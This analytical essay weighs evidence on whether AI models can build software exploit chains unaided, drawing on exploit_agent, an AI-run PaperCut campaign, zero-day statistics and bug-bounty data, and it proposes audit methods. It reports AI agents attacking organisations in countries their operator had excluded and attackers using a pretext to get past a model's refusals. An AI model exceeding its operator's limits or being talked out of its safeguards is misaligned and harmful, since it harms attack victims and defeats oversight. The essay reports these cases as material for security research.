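A server on the internet often has no sandbox between the program that handles outside requests and the data attackers want. Edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, are similarly exposed because they connect a company's network to the internet. Attackers were turning to business systems before AI could build chains. According to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025*, 43 of the 90 zero-days that Google saw attackers use in 2025 were in business technology, while detected browser attacks fell to a record low.

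One such flaw, which Hacktron's AI agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access products, let a stranger run commands without logging in. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that one group was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure and five more within seven. Some attackers installed cryptocurrency miners, so at least part of the gain went to people who wanted money and needed no chain.

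The criminal zero-day exploit that Google reported in May 2026 also relied on a single flaw. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* describes the flaw as a logic error in an administration tool that let attackers skip the second step of a login.

### The server that turned patches into attacks

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) reports that Google's researchers found an unsecured server running a system called exploit_agent. The system compared popular web applications before and after a patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* adds that it ran round the clock and attacked without anyone's approval. Google says this is the first time it has seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting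 vulnerabilities with no human involved.

The server also held data stolen from victims, but this doesn't prove that exploit_agent broke into their systems. Other scripts on the server guessed passwords, and a note in a configuration file called exploit_agent a pilot. Press accounts of the report give no success rate. They also don't describe exploit_agent joining vulnerabilities across sandboxes, but attacks on web applications rarely require this. Google sells AI models and security services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

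Google expects human involvement to fall further and attacks to become stealthier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, or between mid-February and mid-May 2027. OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* reports one to three months. The forecast concerns whole intrusions, so it could come true even if no attack uses a browser exploit chain.

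Google also counts the zero-days that attackers exploit. The annual totals in the table come from *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), and the 2026 figures come from TechRadar. The 2026 total is the monthly average multiplied by eight.

| Period | Exploited zero-days | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 78 | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 90 | 7.5 |
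| January to August 2026 | About 88 | 11 |
| August 2026 alone | 22 | 22 |

August accounts for much of the rise. The other seven months of 2026 averaged between nine and ten vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2023. Because Google counts individual vulnerabilities, one chain can add several to the total. BlueMoon's three flaws and two in the print software PaperCut could make up five of August's 22, if Google counted them all.

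Attackers are exploiting more n-days too. Help Net Security reports that Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google suggests that n-days explain most of the growth. Its rounded monthly averages rose by about seven for all exploited vulnerabilities and about three for zero-days, so n-days account for a little over half of the increase.

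### The PaperCut attacks

Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026) describes a first wave of attacks in late August that chained two zero-days, one to bypass the login and the other to run code with the server program's privileges. PaperCut issued emergency fixes on 28 August. Nothing in the account suggests that the chain escaped a sandbox or that AI was involved.

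Three days later, a probably Russian-speaking attacker began a much larger campaign using the same two flaws. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026), the attacker went from an empty workspace to running code on a real victim's server in under four hours. The campaign reached at least 440 servers in 48 countries, and at one point broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The attacker's AI agents ran on a DeepSeek model inside OpenAI's Codex scaffold.

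There is strong evidence that AI ran most of this campaign, but weaker evidence that it built the exploits. GreyNoise, which investigated the campaign, told SC Media that the "overwhelming majority" of tasks were autonomous, with a handful of apparent human interruptions. The agents even broke into organisations in countries their operator had told them to avoid. As for the exploits, Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d'agents IA* says agents took part in developing and testing them, whereas TechRadar says only that the attacker probably used AI for this. Either way, the agents didn't have to discover that the two flaws worked together, because the first wave had already shown it.

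### Whether chains ever limited most harm

A third group of security specialists thinks exploit chains account for only a small part of the damage attackers do. John Hultquist of Google said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale. In *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026), Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, described the AI-driven attacks of November as unsophisticated but numerous and fast.

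Attackers with stolen passwords often don't need exploits. ITPro reports that one criminal used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in less than six hours.

The work after a break-in can also limit attackers more than the break-in itself. The PaperCut attacker gained control of the whole Windows network at only 12 of 395 organisations (3 per cent). At some organisations, the attacker took no further action for days. This is weak evidence of a labour shortage, though, because GreyNoise doesn't know whether the attacker meant to use the access or pass it on.

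Attackers already have far more vulnerabilities than they use. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed that year, according to Help Net Security.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited vulnerabilities, makes a similar case about Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving security researchers its strongest models. Infosecurity Magazine covered his analysis of 9 November. Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings and had listed 7,349 of them publicly. After removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, Garrity counted 5,276 separate vulnerabilities, 217 of which maintainers had fixed. He added that attackers were exploiting almost none of the flaws with public identifiers.

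Maintainers had fixed 217 of the 37,966 findings, or nearly 0.6 per cent, though the magazine puts the share at less than 0.5 per cent. Most of the findings had never reached a maintainer. Garrity's figures imply that maintainers had received about 5,080 of the listed vulnerabilities and fixed about 4 per cent of them.

Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check the findings. In October it said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It has since released a tool that lets maintainers request scans and sort the results themselves, and has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything. It claims that 94.2 per cent of its findings are real. But of the 34 reports analysed by Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Anthropic didn't answer the magazine's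 request for comment on Garrity's analysis.

The lack of exploitation is weaker evidence than it sounds. At Google's rate of one exploited flaw in 431, the expected number exploited out of 217 is about 0.5. Attackers also can't use flaws that Anthropic and the maintainers keep private unless they find them independently. Slow fixing increases that risk, because an attacker with a similar model could rediscover any of the thousands still open. Anthropic can now find flaws easily, but checking and fixing them still depends on people.

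The third view is convincing about the total number of victims but less convincing about specific targets. A spy who wants one cautious person's messages may have no unpatched server or stolen password to use. Criminals may also avoid chains now only because they cost too much, so today's attacks are an uncertain guide to what would happen if chains became cheaper.

### What chains and computing cost

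Google paid XBOW $250,000 for a Chrome full chain, which is a current public price for one. By Playtech's figures, that was about $210,000 more than XBOW's model costs. The difference had to cover XBOW's researchers, its experience from an earlier chain and the risk that someone else would report the flaws first. It is consistent with a shortage of expertise but doesn't measure that shortage. Google sets its reward in advance, so the price doesn't fall when chains become easier to build. Governments and exploit brokers may also pay more than Google.

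Computing power looks easier for criminals to get. Help Net Security reports that thieves who broke into companies' cloud accounts ran up bills of more than $100,000 in a day, over twice what XBOW spent on models for its whole chain. According to TechRadar, resellers offer stolen model access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. If a gang needed only tokens to build chains, it could get them through hacked cloud accounts or from these resellers.

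### Limits on access to models

AI companies can withhold their strongest models or make them refuse hacking requests. This may keep criminals from using the models that come closest to building chains unaided, such as the unreleased model used in Anthropic's October attacks. These limits do less to stop experts, since XBOW used a commercial model.

Attackers also try to get around models' refusals. BlueMoon's code contains a reference to a Google contest for people who break V8, and Proofpoint suspects BlueMoon's developers may have used the contest as a pretext to get past a model's safeguards. The operator of exploit_agent used commercial models but also ran other models on his own computers, where no company can switch them off.

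Restrictions can therefore work only until open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up. These models trailed the best closed models in the tests described earlier, but the tests differ too much to estimate the lag in months. If the lag were nine months, and if Anthropic's October model can build chains unaided, an open-weight model would match it around July 2027. States with their own AI developers might not need to wait that long.

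### If models can join the links too

Once models can build whole chains without specialists, employing specialists stops being much of an advantage. The table compares the likely effects.

| Group | Bugs are cheap, chains need experts | Chains are cheap too |
|---|---|---|
| States with chain builders | Gain most, and can use chains more freely | Have more chains, but so do their rivals |
| Commercial spyware makers | Gain, because costs fall and few others can compete | Lose customers who can build their own chains, but can still sell delivery and support |
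| States that buy spyware | Gain little, and still depend on suppliers | Gain independence from suppliers |
| Criminals | Gain against servers, edge devices and web applications | Gain most, because browsers and phones come within reach |

If chains also became cheap, the advantage would shift from spyware makers to criminals. How much the criminals could earn would depend on the rest of the work, such as turning stolen data into money. If that takes one person two working days per victim, a gang of five can handle about 50 victims a month, however cheap its chains are. That limit would rise only if agents took over this work as well, and in the PaperCut campaign they had already begun to harvest passwords by themselves.

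## Observations that would settle the dispute

People on both sides can claim the same exploit chain as support, because they rarely agree in advance on what would count against their view. The table lists nine observations that could fix this. The "compute view" is that models given enough computing power will build full chains without skilled help. The "expert view" is that a skilled person will still have to make some decisions.

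| Observation | Reading in December 2026 | Favours the compute view | Favours the expert view | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider repeats a full chain from one instruction and logs all human help | Claims by OpenAI and Anthropic; Root.cz found no independent repetition of Anthropic's | Success with no technical help | Failures that a short hint cures | An easy target or hidden failures |
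| Expert hours per chain in one team's successive reports | XBOW went from two months to six days | Hours keep falling towards zero | Hours level off | Teams learn, and targets change |
| Experts and novices use the same model | Anecdotes, such as Calif's newcomer to browsers | Novices do as well | Experts succeed far more often | A scaffold that contains expert advice |
| Share of unaided runs that produce a full chain on a default installation | Successes reported without failure counts | A rate high enough to pay for itself | Rare, expensive successes | Counting reruns of a finished exploit |
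| A chain against a target with little debugging access | Photographs from a locked Pixel 9, on Anthropic's account | An unaided full chain | Success only where debugging is easy | Developers with special access |
| Full-chain awards from Google since April 2026 | XBOW's was the first of $250,000 | Many awards, some to newcomers | Few awards, all to specialists | Awards don't show who did the work |
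| AI-assisted entries at the hacking contest Pwn2Own | AI's share of the work is unclear | An unaided entry breaks a browser or phone | Only expert-led entries do | Undeclared use of AI |
| Brokers' prices for full chains | Mostly secret | Prices fall although defences improve | Prices hold or rise | Demand and hardening also move prices |
| Zero-day chains in real attacks, with proof that AI built them | BlueMoon was a real chain, but nobody has proved that AI built it | Records of a model building one alone | Records of experts choosing the links | Secrecy |

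### A log of every intervention

An outside body such as AISI could run the first test. It would choose the target after the developer had frozen the model and scaffold, so that nobody could tune them for that target. It would also announce how many runs would count. The log would provide the step-by-step record missing from Anthropic's October account.

Each entry should give the time, the person's experience and exact words, the minutes they spent, and what the model was doing. The testers also need to agree beforehand on which kinds of help disqualify a run.

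| Kind of help | Example | Still unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Restarting a test machine | Yes |
| Safety | Blocking a dangerous action without suggesting another | Yes |
| Quality control | OpenAI's experts telling Astra that its test browser lacked some mitigations | No, but report it separately |
| Direction | Pedhapati ending sessions that were going in circles | No |
| Technical content | Calif's four-word hint | No |

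People can also help between runs, by stopping one early or rewriting the scaffold, so the log has to cover the whole project.

It is still unclear whether the model needed Calif's hint. Testers could answer this kind of question by saving the session just before each hint, then restarting ten copies from that point without it. If eight copies succeed anyway, the hint only saved time. If none does, the model probably needed it.

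Nobody could publish such a log immediately, because it would contain a working attack. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw and withholds technical details for another 45 days after the fix. Under those rules, a log from 1 December 2026 might not appear until mid-April 2027. The testers could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the log at once, so that readers could later check that nobody had edited it.

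### Whether expert hours level off

Falling expert hours fit both views at first. The compute view predicts that they will approach zero, while the expert view predicts a minimum that better models don't remove. Suppose each new model cuts the removable part of the work by the same proportion and leaves a fixed part F. Three successive reports of H₁, H₂ and H₃ hours then give

F = (H₁H₃ − H₂²)/(H₁ + H₃ − 2H₂)

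If the reports for three projects are 20, 10 and 5 hours, the estimated fixed part is zero. If the middle report is 8 hours instead, the estimate is four hours, so a two-hour difference in one report changes which view the series supports. Hacktron's figures, about 20 hours in April and "limited nudges" in July, are too rough for this estimate. Teams would need to keep timesheets and report more than three projects.

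The targets also have to be comparable. Attacking the same version of Chrome again wouldn't guarantee this, because the newer model may have learned from the team's published account of the first attack.

### A trial of experts and novices

A controlled trial could repeat XBOW's project with and without experts, as suggested earlier, and add a third group of ordinary programmers who are new to exploit building. This group would direct the same model with the same budget and deadline. Referees would test each chain on fresh machines without knowing which group had produced it.

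If experts really succeed 80 per cent of the time and novices 40 per cent, the trial needs about 23 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At XBOW's $40,000 per project, the model charges for all 46 people would total $1.84 million. A cheaper trial could give everyone known flaws and grade partial progress, as ExploitBench does, but it would leave much of the judgement about which flaws to combine untested.

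If experts do far better than novices and the unaided runs, that would support the expert view. If all three groups do equally well, that would support the compute view. If novices match the experts but the unaided runs fail, the model would still need a person, but that person wouldn't have to be an expert.

### Success rates and harder targets

A single chain built without human help could be a fluke, so the share of runs that succeed matters more. One practical threshold is the break-even rate. If each run costs $40,000 and a full chain earns $250,000, 16 per cent of runs must succeed to cover the cost. At 5 per cent, a chain would cost $800,000 on average, and an expert who raised the rate would be worth hiring. Cheaper models would lower the break-even rate.

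Google offers rewards for exploiting a target that is hard to debug, the Pixel phone with its Titan M2 security chip. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* reports that Google will pay up to $1.5 million for an exploit that takes over the phone and the chip without any action by the owner and persists, and up to $750,000 for one that doesn't persist. If an unaided model earned either reward, that would support the compute view much more strongly than another Chrome chain would.

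### What Google's rewards show

Google's bug bounties suggest which work it thinks AI has made easier. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that the 2026 rules set a base reward of $500 for a memory-safety flaw in Chrome, with more for flaws that attackers can reach and exploit. SecurityWeek adds that Google is phasing out bonuses for arbitrary memory access and for running code, after a surge in AI-driven reports. Google kept the full-chain reward at up to $250,000, or 500 times the base reward.

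This pattern fits the expert view, but it only reflects conditions in spring 2026, when Google set the prices. If Google began receiving many full exploit chains and cut the reward for those too, that would support the compute view.

The number of awards is harder to interpret, because experts who work faster with AI would also win more of them. Awards to people with no record in browser research would be more informative. The figures also arrive late. XBOW finished its chain on 7 August, but its account did not appear until 13 October, according to ilSoftware.it's *Chrome violato in 6 giorni con l'AI*.

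A count of awards would miss some exploit chains. As of December 2024, Google paid only the first person to report a flaw and paid nothing for flaws reported through a broker, according to Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*. Brokers may pay more, according to the same page. A drop in awards could therefore mean that people who build chains are selling them elsewhere, or that Google's own AI is finding the flaws first.

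### Pwn2Own in 2026

The Zero Day Initiative, part of the security business TrendAI, runs Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers attack current products for prizes. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that contestants in May earned $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days. *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026) reports that contestants in Ireland in October earned $1,262,000 for 98 zero-days.

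The average payment per flaw thus fell from about $27,600 to $12,900. It would be wrong to attribute this fall to AI, because the organisers set the prizes and the targets differed. Berlin focused on business software, while Ireland included phones, printers and smart-home devices.

Pwn2Own is a good check on whether an exploit chain works. Contestants in Berlin attacked fully updated software in its default configuration (OpenNET, *На соревновании Pwn2Own в Берлине продемонстрированы взломы RHEL, Windows 11 и AI-агентов*). Orange Tsai won $175,000 there by combining four logic bugs to escape Microsoft Edge's sandbox (Infosecurity Magazine, *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*, 2026). At the contest in Ireland, exploits for Google's Pixel 10 earned $560,000, or 44 per cent of the prize money (Kovacs, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*, 2026).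 One Pixel 10 attack won a record prize and overturned the final standings (Antipov, *98 уязвимостей за три дня. Pwn2Own раздал участникам больше $1,26 млн*, 2026).

The results are much less useful for judging who or what built the chains. OpenNET's list from Berlin gives the targets, types of flaw and prizes, but not the contestants' tools. Orange Tsai's chain may be purely human work, or a model may have found some of the bugs.

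Failed attempts are also ambiguous. Attempts on Safari and Firefox failed in Berlin, and OpenNET attributes every failure there to the time limit. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026) records that a team couldn't get its printer exploit working in time. AI may also prevent some entries by finding flaws first. Kumari reports that GPT-5.5 found a Firefox flaw that Mozilla fixed two days before the Berlin contest, though nobody has shown that a contestant was relying on it.

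The organisers could make Pwn2Own a much better test by asking contestants to declare how they used AI and how many hours experts worked. They could also add a category in which a model works from one instruction on the organisers' own machines.

### Brokers and real attacks

Broker prices would be informative if outsiders could see what buyers paid. If exploit chains of the same quality sold for less even as targets' defences improved, that would suggest that skilled labour had become less scarce. A steady price would be harder to interpret, because better defences might be making chains more difficult to build while AI makes the work cheaper.

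Evidence from attacks has to show both that attackers used a zero-day chain and that AI built it. The cases known so far tend to show only one. Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* (2025) describes a campaign against about 30 organisations in which, Anthropic estimates, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The evidence of AI involvement is strong because Anthropic could see the requests to its own model, but the attackers used mostly open-source tools and little advanced exploit development. In the BlueMoon case, the chain was real but the signs of AI help were inconclusive.

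Session records from a model provider or a captured server would be the best proof. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines leave no records with a provider, so investigators may catch only the less careful groups.

### Popular signals that prove little

Counts of flaws are poor evidence about chains. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Exploit Chrome V8 with High Success Rate* (2026) relays Brumley's figures of a 73 per cent success rate against V8 and no sandbox escapes by leading models. The high rate didn't show that models could build a chain alone. Nor did the lack of escapes mean that experts using a model would fail, since XBOW's experts and agents finished their chain five days after the 2 August summary. Contest totals have the same weakness. *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (Muncaster, 2026) reports 32 flaws on a day with 21 entries. Some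 entries must have used several flaws, but the total doesn't show how many entries crossed a sandbox.

A video of Calculator opening proves that an attack ran a program once, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed or who chose the links in the exploit chain. Hacktron's attack on Discord and XBOW's attack on Chrome both ended with Calculator opening, although the Chrome attack was much harder.

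The absence of known AI-built chains in real attacks is also weak evidence, because attackers hide their methods and AI companies restrict their strongest models. Even when a software maker confirms an attack, outsiders may learn little about it. Google confirmed that attackers had used the libxslt flaw in Chrome but did not answer when Information Age asked what the attacks involved (*Melbourne researcher discovers Chrome bug in 27yo code*).

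### How far one result should change someone's mind

Suppose someone starts with 1 to 1 odds between the best models being able to build full chains alone ("autonomy") and still needing experts ("dependence"). An outside body then announces a single run, audits it, and sees the model succeed without help.

Under autonomy, the chance of this result might be 60 per cent, because even a capable model can fail. Under dependence it might be 5 per cent, to allow for luck, an unusually easy target or a mistake in the audit. These are judgements, not measurements. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the two chances:

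new odds = 1 × 0.60/0.05 = 12 to 1

The probability of autonomy rises from 50 per cent to 12/13, or about 92 per cent. The table uses the same rule for other results, starting from 50 per cent each time. The chances in its last row are also assumptions.

| Result | Chance under autonomy | Chance under dependence | New probability of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One announced run succeeds | 60% | 5% | 92% |
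| One announced run fails | 40% | 95% | 30% |
| At least one of ten runs succeeds, with no count of the failures | Over 99% | 40% | 71% |
| A year passes with no proven AI-built chain in a real attack | 80% | 98% | 45% |

The third row shows why the number of runs matters. A model that succeeds only 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If a company publishes only the success, readers have much weaker evidence than if the model had succeeded in a single run announced in advance.

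People who distrust the audit can use their own figures. Someone who puts the chance of success under dependence at 20 per cent would reach odds of 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. But both sides should write their figures down before the run, because afterwards it is easy to claim to have expected the result.
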